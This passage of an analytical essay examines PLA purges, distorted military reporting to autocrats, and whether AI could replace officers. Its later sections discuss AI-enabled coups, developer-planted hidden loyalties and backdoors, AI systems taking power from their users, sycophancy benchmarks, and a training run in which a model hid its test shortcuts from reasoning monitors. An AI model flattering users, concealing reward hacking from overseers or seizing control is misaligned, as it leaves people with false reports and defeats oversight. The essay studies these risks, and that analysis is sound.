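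Christopher Nye, a pseudonymous analyst of Chinese elite politics, replies in *The Mountaintop Mirage* (2026) that the capable army will not appear. He argues that the PLA's formal procedures work badly and that officers get things done through personal ties. His example is Zhang Youxia, who as a 26-year-old company commander in Vietnam in 1979 asked for a whole battalion, four times the size of his own unit, to go around a hill he could not take from the front. His regimental commander agreed, and the attack succeeded. Nye attributes this partly to Zhang's ability and partly to his father, a founding general of the PLA. Nye expects that after the purge, generals will cut the ties that inspectors might call a clique, and will then stop taking the initiative and passing on honest assessments.

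Wuthnow and Nye agree that future commanders will be less able to restrain Xi, but disagree over whether they will be good at their jobs. The answer depends partly on how personal networks affected the flow of information before the purge. Officers who trust each other can admit problems without going on record, and a powerful patron can pass unwelcome news to the ruler. But patrons also hide their clients' failures. According to Lin and colleagues, corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force goes back to its creation in 2015, and Xi did not remove its commanders until 2023. Either the force's networks hid the corruption from him for years, or he knew about it and waited to act. Nye's argument is strongest on initiative and coordination, and weaker on honest reporting.

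Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, makes the most direct claim about information, that frightened officers will agree with Xi, avoid each other and send him distorted reports. The reasoning matches the models of candor described earlier, and Yang cites Putkaradze's model of deception in support. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that it is happening in the PLA. Nye also relies on indirect evidence because he finds the army too secretive to observe. He looks instead at civilian officials, who have responded to similar pressure by doing as little as possible.

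The available measurements are of military exercises. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of an event that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April operation looked hastily arranged, and the command responsible announced the operation's name only on the second day. The December exercise was better planned and came a week after Xi had appointed a new commander for the area, which fits Wuthnow's view that such damage is temporary. Bonny Lin, who directs the CSIS work, notes that both delays may have had political causes. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, but the number on the Indian border has hardly changed.

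These figures don't show whether commanders reported the results honestly. In the same collection, Suyash Desai suggests that fear could make exercises more scripted, because an unscripted one might fail. It could also make them more rigorous, because officers want to demonstrate discipline.

A more specific danger is that Xi loses independent sources of information about the army. Wuthnow writes that Xi's earlier reforms gave him several ways to watch it, including separate systems for personnel, military justice and discipline. The purge has removed leaders of the first two. Lin and colleagues also count two leaders of the discipline inspectors as purged or potentially purged, but the inspectors still run the investigations, and their chief is now the only officer on the commission with Xi. The chief could become a threat himself, as Iraq's security chief did in 1973. More immediately,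 nobody of similar rank can tell Xi when the inspectors are wrong, and the inspectors have reason to overstate both the corruption they find and their success in removing it.

The purge may have made Xi more sceptical for now. Wuthnow points out that Xi cannot be certain the inspectors have found every faulty weapon or false report, which gives him a reason to avoid a major war. Like the ruler who knows that 40 of his 90 "ready" brigades are not ready, Xi can hold back without knowing which units to trust. His scepticism could fade as inspectors report progress.

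### What outsiders cannot see

Foreign analysts struggle to establish even who commands the PLA. In November 2026 they identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). The CSIS database covers only lieutenant generals and above because too little is public about lower ranks, yet colonels and major generals write or approve most readiness reports. Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* notes that the PLA has been withholding the full text of its new regulations, so outsiders cannot read how they define a false report.

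Settling the argument would require evidence like that captured by American forces in Baghdad, including the PLA's own estimates for an operation against Taiwan, the version that reached Xi, and some record of what happened to the officers who wrote them. Foreigners lack such evidence. For example, when the first submarine of a new nuclear-powered class sank at a shipyard in Wuhan in 2024, they learned of it from satellite images, and they still do not know when Xi learned of it, or from whom.

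## Whether AI could replace the officers a ruler fears

Coup-proofing exists because a ruler needs officers who could overthrow him. If machines could do their work, he might need neither the officers nor the precautions. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier examined this idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. The hopeful version of it has three steps:

1. An able officer is dangerous because soldiers follow him and because he may want power for himself.
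2. An AI system can be just as able without having followers or wanting power.
3. A ruler with AI commanders therefore no longer has to give up skill to get loyalty.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes two ways for an autocrat to use AI. He can monitor subordinates more closely, so that he can risk employing able ones, or he can substitute AI for them. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has explained why substitution appeals to her. She said that some of RT's news presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and "won't get arrested".

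Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the idea of replacing officers with AI furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought. They point out that even dictators have to earn the allegiance of the soldiers and officials they depend on. AI that surpassed the best human experts would let one person replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Davidson and colleagues mainly fear that a president or general would use such systems to overthrow a constitution, which they count as a coup even if he is already head of state. The same systems would protect a dictator who faces no constitutional limits from coups by his officers.

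### Watching the officers

Even a mediocre monitoring system could change whom a ruler appoints. In the commander example, a ruler with a 30 percent chance of being toppled if defeated preferred a loyalist to an abler general who was 15 percent likely to betray him. A system that stopped three in ten plots by either commander would just barely make the abler general the better choice.

Software can also replace informers, who have interests of their own. Gunitsky cites China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to withdraw it under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler who monitored his army this closely could expect similar pressure from armed soldiers.

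Every such system needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that a low threshold harms innocent people and a high one misses real threats, so rulers swing between the two. Suppose five of a ruler's 1,000 senior officers are plotting. With a low threshold, the system might flag four of them and 2 percent of the loyal officers, giving him 24 suspects, 20 of them loyal. If he arrests all 24, the other officers learn that loyalty will not protect them. With a high threshold, it might flag two plotters and two loyal officers, leaving three plotters at large.

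Monitoring also doesn't replace the people who make arrests. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that those who carry out a regime's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler who relies on monitoring therefore still needs loyal troops near the palace.

### The work that officers do

Substitution could cover some of an officer corps' jobs and not others, and each job gives a plotter something different.

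| Job | What it involves | What it offers a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finding and tracking forces | A chance to hide the movement of troops |
| Staff work | Plans, supplies and records | Knowledge of where every unit is |
| Advice | Assessing the situation and recommending a course | Influence over what the ruler fears |
| Command | Giving orders to units | Authority to send troops to the palace |
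| Fighting | Using the weapons | The force itself, and a choice to join, resist or stand aside |

In late 2026, armies use AI mostly for sensing, staff work and advice. Much of this work relies on decision-support systems, which gather reports and sensor data and offer commanders assessments or options. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples. American forces also used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026) that draws on Bloomberg.

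Human officers still hold command, at least formally. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI systems. Machines do more of the fighting than they did a few years ago, but usually under human control. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, noted that people still flew most drones in the Ukraine war by hand.

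### China's purchases

China is the obvious place to look for AI replacing officers, since Xi has removed most of his senior generals while urging the PLA to adopt AI. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for software to predict the course of events from news reports. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A third was for a way to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, though it is unclear from the request whether these people were soldiers.

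The requests show what PLA units wanted but not what they got. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced.

In their summary, they write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but in their conclusions they say only that this "may" be a reason for its interest. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, the same three researchers write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to weak, inexperienced officers.

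The leaders in these accounts distrust their officers' skill, so they would want AI even if every officer were loyal. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, likewise describes AI as a substitute for the combat experience that the PLA lacks.

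Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that if corruption persists at the top, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. She thinks that an AI "command brain" is still distant, however. The RAND study found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up decisions in battle.

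Jaehwan Lim, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, searched the PLA's newspaper for support for replacing officers with AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Over the same period, articles insisting that the human commander has the final decision rose from 45 to 153, and almost nothing argued for replacing him. Officers have an obvious interest in this view, and Lim allows that they may be defending their standing against both algorithms and politicians. But the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, so Xi has at least let it keep publishing this view while he buys AI and unmanned systems.

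The PLA also published the requests before Xi removed He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, so they cannot be a response to the nearly empty commission of 2026. New requests for systems that bypass the generals would be the best evidence that Xi wants machines because he fears his generals.

### Three imagined armies

No ruler has yet replaced his officers with AI, so the idea has to be tested on imagined cases, by considering who could stage a coup in each of the three armies below.

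An AI staff could draft plans, allocate supplies and combine reports while human officers command the battalions. This would remove one post that is dangerous to the ruler, that of the chief of staff who compares reports from the ruler's rival forces. However, the AI might not compare those reports accurately.

The officers with troops near the capital remain, and they matter most. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the rest of the army could not intervene. They also imagine a new method, in which plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has succeeded. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect others to join, this would help the plotters more than seizing a radio station.

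An AI staff might also lead a ruler to appoint more loyalists. Suppose it raises the loyal commander's chance of victory from 50 to 65 percent and the able commander's from 80 to 85, because the weaker commander has more to gain. Without AI, the ruler switches to the able commander once the chance that defeat would topple him passes about 41 percent. With AI, he keeps the loyalist until that chance passes about 60 percent, because choosing the loyalist now lowers the chance of victory by 20 percentage points instead of 30. If AI helped able commanders more than weak ones, the ruler would appoint fewer loyalists.

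In an army with **a human staff and AI weapons**, officers plan and give orders, and drones and robots carry them out. An officer with authority over enough weapons no longer has to persuade soldiers to follow him. A plotter who needs ten human commanders risks being reported to the ruler each time he approaches one, but an officer who controls the same force through a computer does not have to approach anyone. Fewer people in this army could attempt a coup, but each of them is more dangerous than an ordinary general.

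The ruler could require his own approval for every mission, but then the weapons would be useless whenever he was out of reach, as Saddam often was in the last weeks of his rule. He could instead divide the weapons among several officers, but that is counterbalancing again, which usually makes coordination harder.

Rulers have more to gain from AI weapons if they fear soldiers standing aside more than they fear coups. Machines would not hesitate before a crowd the way Chinese commanders did in 1989. Davidson and colleagues regard human reluctance to obey illegal orders as one of the main historical checks on power. But this reluctance has also protected rulers, because soldiers can refuse to follow a coup plotter.

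A ruler whose staff and weapons are all AI has no officers left to suspect. The people who could overthrow him are those who can change what the systems do, break into them, or give orders in his name. If the whole army obeys one man, whoever controls access to him becomes very powerful. Saddam's son and secretary had some of this power, and an illness like Asad's in 1984 would give it to whoever held the ruler's passwords.

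Davidson and colleagues add that military systems designed in a hurry by one developer's AI might share flaws. A plotter who found one could exploit it in every unit that runs the software, instead of having to win over human commanders one at a time. A developer could also give the systems a hidden loyalty that the army's tests fail to find.

The idea that an AI system does not want power is also an assumption. Davidson and colleagues consider a case in which plotters seize power using AI systems whose real goals differ from the plotters' own, then lose it to those systems. A ruler who replaced his officers with such systems would run the same risk.

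### Engineers and suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that automating an army, or a state, moves power to the engineers who keep the machines working. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard, which eventually auctioned off the empire. The engineers who run a ruler's surveillance system decide which warnings reach him and in what form. During Prigozhin's mutiny in 2023, Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier suggest that in a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the rebel could delay the alerts by a few hours, without needing to command any troops.

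The objection assumes that AI systems will keep needing engineers. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects these systems to become fully autonomous soon, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI eventually to develop its own successors. If that happens, the engineers would lose their leverage over the ruler, but he would also lose the people best able to tell him that a system had gone wrong. Whoever directed the last human engineers would have shaped the AI systems that followed.

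Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems and will have to rent them. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's large new data centre in Abu Dhabi. Suppliers can withdraw service for reasons unrelated to the customer. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, which shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. An army that relied on those models for staff work would have lost that support during the shutdown, even if all its officers were loyal.

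A foreign AI supplier may be less likely than a general to join a palace plot, because it has no following in the country and is unlikely to want to govern it. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreigners to guard them, from the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors to the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor to build in 2011. But a foreign supplier may be less reliable than a general in a war that its own government opposes.

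China depends less on foreign firms than the Gulf states do, but private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build its leading models, and the PLA has requested chips designed by the American firms Nvidia and AMD. PLA researchers in the RAND study worry about backdoors, or concealed ways into a system that an enemy could use. A ruler can guard against being cut off by a supplier by running a model on his own computers, but then he needs more engineers at home.

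### How much risk a ruler should accept

The commander example gives a rough idea of how trustworthy an AI commander would have to be. Suppose it wins with probability 0.8, like the able general, and defeat topples the ruler with probability 0.3. If nobody turns the system against him, he survives with probability 0.94. The loyal human commander gives him 0.83. Let x be the chance that someone turns the AI commander against him. He should prefer it if

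(1 − x) × 0.94 > 0.83

This holds when x is below about 11 percent.

Better fighting raises this limit only slightly. An AI commander that won 90 percent of its wars would be worth a risk of up to 14 percent, and one that never lost would be worth up to 17 percent. A ruler facing a limited enemy therefore has little reason to accept a larger risk of losing control for a better army. If defeat would topple him 60 percent of the time, he would already prefer the able general to the loyalist. An AI commander that fought as well as the general would then be the better choice as long as x was below 15 percent, the general's chance of betrayal.

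Nobody has the data to estimate x, but small risks add up quickly. Suppose a few engineers have full access to the system, and each is as trustworthy as the loyal commander, with a 2 percent chance of betrayal. If any one of them could turn the system against the ruler alone, the risk is about 10 percent with five engineers and just over the limit with six.

### Whether engineers are easier to watch

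A ruler can reply that he could watch six engineers far more easily than an officer corps of thousands. His security service could follow them everywhere and read everything they wrote, and computers can record every change they make. The engineers would also have no soldiers to lead against him. He could require two of them to approve each change, which would reduce the risk to below 1 percent if the six decided independently.

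The weakness of this reply is that the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. A policeman can recognise and report a general who sends tanks towards the palace without orders, but an engineer's sabotage may look like ordinary maintenance. Only another engineer could tell the difference, so the ruler would have to trust the engineers who did the watching. Engineers who review each other's work every day would also find it easy to plot together, which undermines the calculation for two approvals.

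A ruler could separate the engineers, or buy systems from competing suppliers and use each to check the other. Davidson and colleagues recommend several independent suppliers for democracies that want to prevent coups, and a dictator who did the same would be counterbalancing with software. Like officers under divided command, the engineers would find it harder to conspire but also harder to discover each other's mistakes. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no one person be able to direct enough military AI for a coup, but a dictator would be very unlikely to apply that rule to himself.

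A ruler would then face the loyalty-competence tradeoff when choosing engineers. A mediocre loyalist might miss a fault or an intruder, while the ablest engineers have the least to fear from a change of regime because they could find work under the next ruler or abroad. They are also hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidized their mortgages, and exempted them from that autumn's mobilization. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it must keep them all content. Xi could dismiss dozens of generals and fill their posts with acting officers, but a ruler who suspected the engineers running his army's AI might have to leave them in place.

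## Whether AI would give a ruler accurate reports

A ruler who could trust the engineers running his AI would still need to know whether its reports were true. There is a good case that they would be. The threat of losing his pension, family or command keeps a brigade commander quiet, but a computer has none of these to lose. Cameras, satellites and engine monitors can also send their data straight to the capital. When three headquarters in a row each passed on 60 percent of the bad news, about 22 percent reached the ruler. A direct link would deliver everything the sensor picked up.

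Officers have sometimes hidden things that a machine could easily count. In June 1967, a camera on each Egyptian airfield would have shown Nasser by mid-morning how many aircraft he had lost, a number Amer did not report until the evening. Fingerprint scanners at pay desks would have exposed many of Iraq's 50,000 ghost soldiers, but only if Maliki had wanted them installed.

### What a sensor adds

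In the earlier example, 50 of a ruler's 100 brigades were ready but 90 commanders said theirs were, so 56 percent of the reports of readiness were true. Giving the reports to an AI model does not improve that figure, because the 50 honest commanders and the 40 dishonest ones sent the same message and cannot be told apart from it.

Training a model on such reports can make things worse. Engineers might teach it to predict readiness from each brigade's size, equipment and location, and mark it correct whenever it matched the commander's report. A model that matched every report would score 100 percent and be wrong about 40 brigades, and the score would make the ruler more confident in the false reports.

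Suppose the ruler also has a sensor that catches 70 percent of unready brigades, whether or not their commanders lie, and never raises a false alarm. Of the 40 unready brigades that claim to be ready, it catches 28 and misses 12. The ruler is left with 62 brigades that look ready, 50 of which are ready.

| What the ruler relies on | Brigades that look ready | Share that are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, with or without an AI model | 90 | 56% |
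| Sensor only | 65 | 77% |
| Reports and sensor | 62 | 81% |
| Reports and a sensor that lying commanders can half defeat | 76 | 66% |

If the ruler picks ten of the 62 for an offensive, the chance that all ten are ready is about one in ten, compared with one in 550 when he had only his commanders' reports. Most of the gain comes from the sensor, since the reports add only four percentage points to what it finds alone.

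The sensor may do more good by changing what commanders report. If the penalty is 10 for a discovered lie and 6 for admitting a problem, a commander who thinks he has a 20 percent chance of being caught will lie, because his expected penalty is only 2. The sensor raises the chance to 70 percent and the expected penalty to 7, so he does better to admit the problem. If every commander reasons this way, the ruler learns the state of all 100 brigades, even though the sensor misses three in ten unready ones. The commanders have to know about the sensor and expect the ruler to act on it. If he raises the penalty for admitting a problem above 7, they will go back to lying.

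Real sensors also raise false alarms. A sensor that wrongly flagged a tenth of the ready brigades as unready would make five honest commanders appear to have lied. If the ruler punished them, other commanders would learn that honest reporting does not protect them.

Commanders would adapt too. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian apply Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to citizens who learn what a surveillance system looks for and avoid it. A brigade that knows headquarters is counting engine hours can leave its tanks idling in the yard. If such tricks halve the sensor's chance of catching a lying commander, a brigade that looks ready has a 66 percent chance of being ready, not much better than with the reports alone.

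Sensors also measure equipment better than they measure soldiers. In March 2003, engine monitors would probably have placed Iraq's Al-Nida division among the readiest in the army because it had the best tanks, but the division soon lost nearly all its men.

Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that AI needs plentiful data and many chances to train, while war is rare, unpredictable and confusing. His argument applies more to forecasting battles than to counting tanks. A motor pool produces new data every day, and it is easy to check whether an engine starts. It is much harder to learn from peacetime data how a brigade will behave under fire, however good the model.

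### Systems that learn from frightened officers

*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) is the fullest study of this problem in one army. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026, and narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then searched the full texts for Chinese terms and for combinations of terms with nearby phrases. He counted an article as defending human command only if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it. His counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, and he does not offer them as close readings of each article.

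The newspaper defends human command mainly on operational grounds. References to the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered references to party control by well over 20 to one, and the writers argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

They also write knowledgeably about bad data. Lim found some 340 articles linking AI to training data, sampling or data quality, including nine from 2018, 77 from 2025 and 71 from the first half of 2026. They warn, for instance, that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets.

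Officers who falsify data are another regular subject. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. But Lim found no article saying that officers frightened by the purge might falsify the data from which the army's AI will learn. He searched for several combinations of terms and found articles about fraud in civilian statistics, tampering by an enemy, or technical flaws in datasets.

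Lim offers two explanations for the silence. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because doing so would blame Xi's campaign for corrupting the data, or they may not have seen it at all. He does not claim to know which is true, but argues that an army cannot work on a problem in its own press if it cannot name the problem there. The silence is weak evidence about what the army is doing, since classified reports could cover a problem too sensitive for a newspaper. A keyword search could also miss the indirect wording a cautious officer would use. The sudden rise in mentions of "data fabrication" may partly reflect the disciplinary rules that took effect in January, which made false readiness a standard topic.

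Lim's most useful distinction is between systems that depend on human reports and systems that depend on sensors. Software that recognises targets in images or tracks submarines hardly uses readiness reports, so officers' lies do it little harm. Decision-support systems that combine readiness assessments, supply data and personnel records are directly exposed to false reports, and these are the systems that would compensate for commanders the leadership distrusts. In the brigade example, the sensor-based systems resemble the sensor, and the decision-support systems resemble the model that could not improve on 56 percent. Lim does not show that any Chinese military system has yet learned from a false report.

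Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same argument about whole populations. They write that a system trained on a fearful public learns from behaviour that people have already censored or disguised. Officials add distortions to match what the leadership seems to want, suppressing alerts when it demands stability and inflating threats when it demands vigilance. Private suppliers may also overstate how reliable their software is. A leader may mistake the output for knowledge because it looks precise.

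Officials can also change the results directly. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest after losing access to their savings. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning the health codes on their phones red, though Beijing had built the codes to control disease. A general with access to the army's readiness software might raise his brigade's rating in the same way. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for narrower tasks, such as confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects.

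*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) makes an earlier version of this argument. It argues that democracies learn of their mistakes from elections, protests and the press, while autocracies suppress these sources and may hope that machine learning will replace them. Its examples show how badly a technical system can perform when officials supply the data. China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but local authorities did not use it when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings had ended.

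This example supports the warning about human reports, but it is not evidence about AI, since no model had learned from the false figures. Farrell and colleagues' "spiral", in which software trained on a regime's errors leads the regime into larger ones, is still a forecast. The Wuhan case suggests that data local officials do not enter themselves would prevent it. For example, officials would have found it harder to suppress tests of a city's sewage for the virus if someone else had collected the samples.

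### Models that agree with their users

An AI system with accurate data may still give a ruler a distorted answer because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* summarises a June 2026 PLA Daily article that called this tendency a "severe threat". The article warned that sycophancy could confirm choices commanders had already made, by distorting assessments and leaving out alternatives, and it blamed training methods and user feedback. As Liu summarises it, the article did not mention that officers also agree with their superiors, which fits Lim's finding that the newspaper discusses the technical side of such problems and avoids the political side.

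Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking a model a question and then objecting to its answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which traces sycophancy through the stages of training, uses one such test, SycEval, in which a second model judges whether the first has changed its answer. The main score is the rate of "regressive" sycophancy, or giving up a right answer for a wrong one. When Fanous and colleagues introduced SycEval in 2025, they found that three leading assistants did this in about 15 percent of cases. The models gave up a wrong answer for a right one in 44 percent, so yielding can help a user who knows more than the model, but it harms one who knows less.

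Those assistants are now old. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested newer models by asking them to prove false theorems. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, went along with the false claim 29 percent of the time, and OpenAI has since released several better models.

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.1 and Kimi K2 on medical exam questions. Its score adjusts for erratic answer changes, which suggest incompetence more than deference and were most common in small models. Among the Qwen 3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, larger models kept their answers much more reliably than smaller ones. A 70-billion-parameter model from another family deferred more than Qwen 3 models of similar size, so training seems to matter as well as scale.

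Larger models did worse on a different measure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a survey of research, reports that Perez and colleagues had earlier found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Their test asked for views on politics and philosophy, which have no answer key. A ruler's most important questions, such as whether the enemy's population will resist, have no answer key either until the war begins. A model that keeps to its answers on medical exams may therefore still agree with the ruler on those questions.

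Suppose the question is whether the enemy will defend a city. The ruler's guess is right half the time, and the model's is right 90 percent of the time. If the model never yields, the ruler is right 90 percent of the time when they agree. If it switches to his answer in 30 percent of the cases where they differ, he is right only about 72 percent of the time when they end up agreeing. But when the model still disagrees after he has objected, it is right 90 percent of the time. The ruler should trust its objections more than its agreement, just as he should trust a commander who admits that his brigade is unready more than one who says it is ready.

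A model could also become more likely to give in the longer its user pressed it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, which tests how quickly a model changes its position in a long conversation. Rulers sometimes press people this way, as when Putin questioned Naryshkin on television until he got a clear yes.

### When the ruler does the tuning

After a model's initial training, developers adjust it by rewarding some answers and penalizing others, so someone has to decide which answers to reward. The people who grade the answers have careers to protect, even though the model does not. An engineer who marks "the army will not be ready by 2027" as correct leaves a record of agreeing with it. If he fears the ruler, he will mark it wrong, and the model will produce it less often.

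An AI model rewarded for matching someone's opinion has the yes-man problem Prendergast described. When the truth is known quickly, such as whether a tank will start, engineers can train the model on the result instead. For questions such as whether soldiers would fire on a crowd or an ally would join a war, they have only someone's judgement to use, and in an autocracy it will tend to be the ruler's. Farrell and colleagues predicted in 2022 that a leader's ideology would shape the goals of such systems and how their results were interpreted, so that the data would reflect his prejudices back to him.

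A ruler could make an AI's reports less accurate without asking for flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A palace that wanted only a courteous assistant might also get one more inclined to agree with the ruler.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally penalized candor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating, which in training often means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions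 became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If shortcuts increased in step with the signs of them, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the model's reasoning, became 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The ruler who arrested a few candid commanders made a similar mistake when reports of readiness rose from 70 to 90. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

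The punished officers and the model were both penalized for admissions, so they made fewer of them while the conduct continued. An officer who knows that his tanks do not run stays quiet because he foresees what will happen if he admits it. Training, however, makes penalized text less likely whether or not the model has anything like foresight, and Google's figures do not show that this model intended to hide anything. Officers also learn from each other's punishments, so one arrest can silence thousands of them in a day, while a training penalty changes only the model being trained.

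Google could also correct the error more easily than a ruler could. It could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning, compare a second run, and restore a copy of the model saved before the penalty. A ruler cannot run two versions of his army, and if he releases a general from prison, the other generals will still remember the arrest. The Google run concerned the notes a model wrote while solving tasks, and nobody has published a similar measurement for a military assessment. The effect might well be stronger for a ruler who penalized gloomy assessments, because he would be acting on the assessments themselves.

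### What sensors and audits could repair

Independent sensors would most improve reports on equipment, numbers and positions, which are also the facts officers found easiest to hide from Nasser and Maliki. A sensor is independent only if its data reaches the ruler without passing through anyone whose work it checks. Engine monitors on the Republican Guard's seventy painted vehicles would have made no difference if they had sent their data to Qusay, who kept the inspection's result from his father.

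The ruler must also believe the data, and Saddam seems to have doubted the CIA's satellite photographs. A ruler who owned his satellites would have less reason for suspicion, but he would have to trust the people who ran them.

Sycophancy is easier to detect in a model than in an officer. A ruler's staff could ask a model the same question in two separate sessions, noting in one that the ruler expects the enemy to have 10 divisions and in the other that he expects 30. Any difference between the estimates would show how much the model defers to him. The test would not work on a general, because he would remember the first question. The staff could also leave the ruler's opinion out of the question, as Hanson suggested bosses should do with their employees. That would help less if the model had learned from years of the ruler's speeches and the newspapers that praised them.

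A second model might expose errors in the first, but only if it were trained differently. Two models trained on the same readiness reports would agree for the same reason that five intelligence agencies agree when they copy one source. A model from abroad would at least not have been tuned by the ruler.

Auditors who read a model's written reasoning have a further difficulty, because some models have more control than others over what they write there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, notes that Google's Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. Auditors would learn little from the reasoning of a model that could keep incriminating material out of it, and they would also need to know whether anyone had penalized that reasoning during training.

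The auditor is the weak point in all of these checks. If the ruler's system flatters him, or bases a favourable assessment of the army on false data, the auditor has to report it, and he faces the same choice as the brigade commander. A foreign auditor would have less to fear, but to test the system properly he would need to see the army's real condition, which few rulers would show an outsider.

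A ruler could test the model on past wars whose results he already knows, but the test would be only as accurate as the official history. If Saddam's engineers had used his commanders' revised assessments of the 1991 war as the correct answers, a model that classified the war as a defeat would have failed.

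## How accurate reports would change decisions for war

A ruler who overcame these difficulties and received accurate reports about his army might call off a war he was going to lose, or he might start one he had thought too risky. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how false reports lead to war.

### Why a bargain should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose soldiers and money in a war. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war would produce. Explaining a war therefore requires identifying what kept the two sides from reaching such an agreement.

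Suppose a ruler and a neighbouring state both claim a province worth 1 to each of them. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes the whole province. If the ruler wins with probability p, fighting is worth p − 0.1 to him, so he will refuse any smaller share. The neighbour can expect 1 − p − 0.1 from fighting, so it will concede up to p + 0.1. Both sides prefer any division between those two limits to war.

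Let the ruler's true chance of winning be 0.3. The neighbour knows this, but the ruler knows only what his officers tell him.

| Chance of winning he is told | Least he will accept | Most the neighbour will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Any share from 0.20 to 0.40 avoids war |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | A deal is possible, but on fewer terms |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | War |

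The ruler who is told 0.6 goes to war expecting a return of 0.5. The war is actually worth 0.2 to him, half of what the neighbour would have conceded without a fight.

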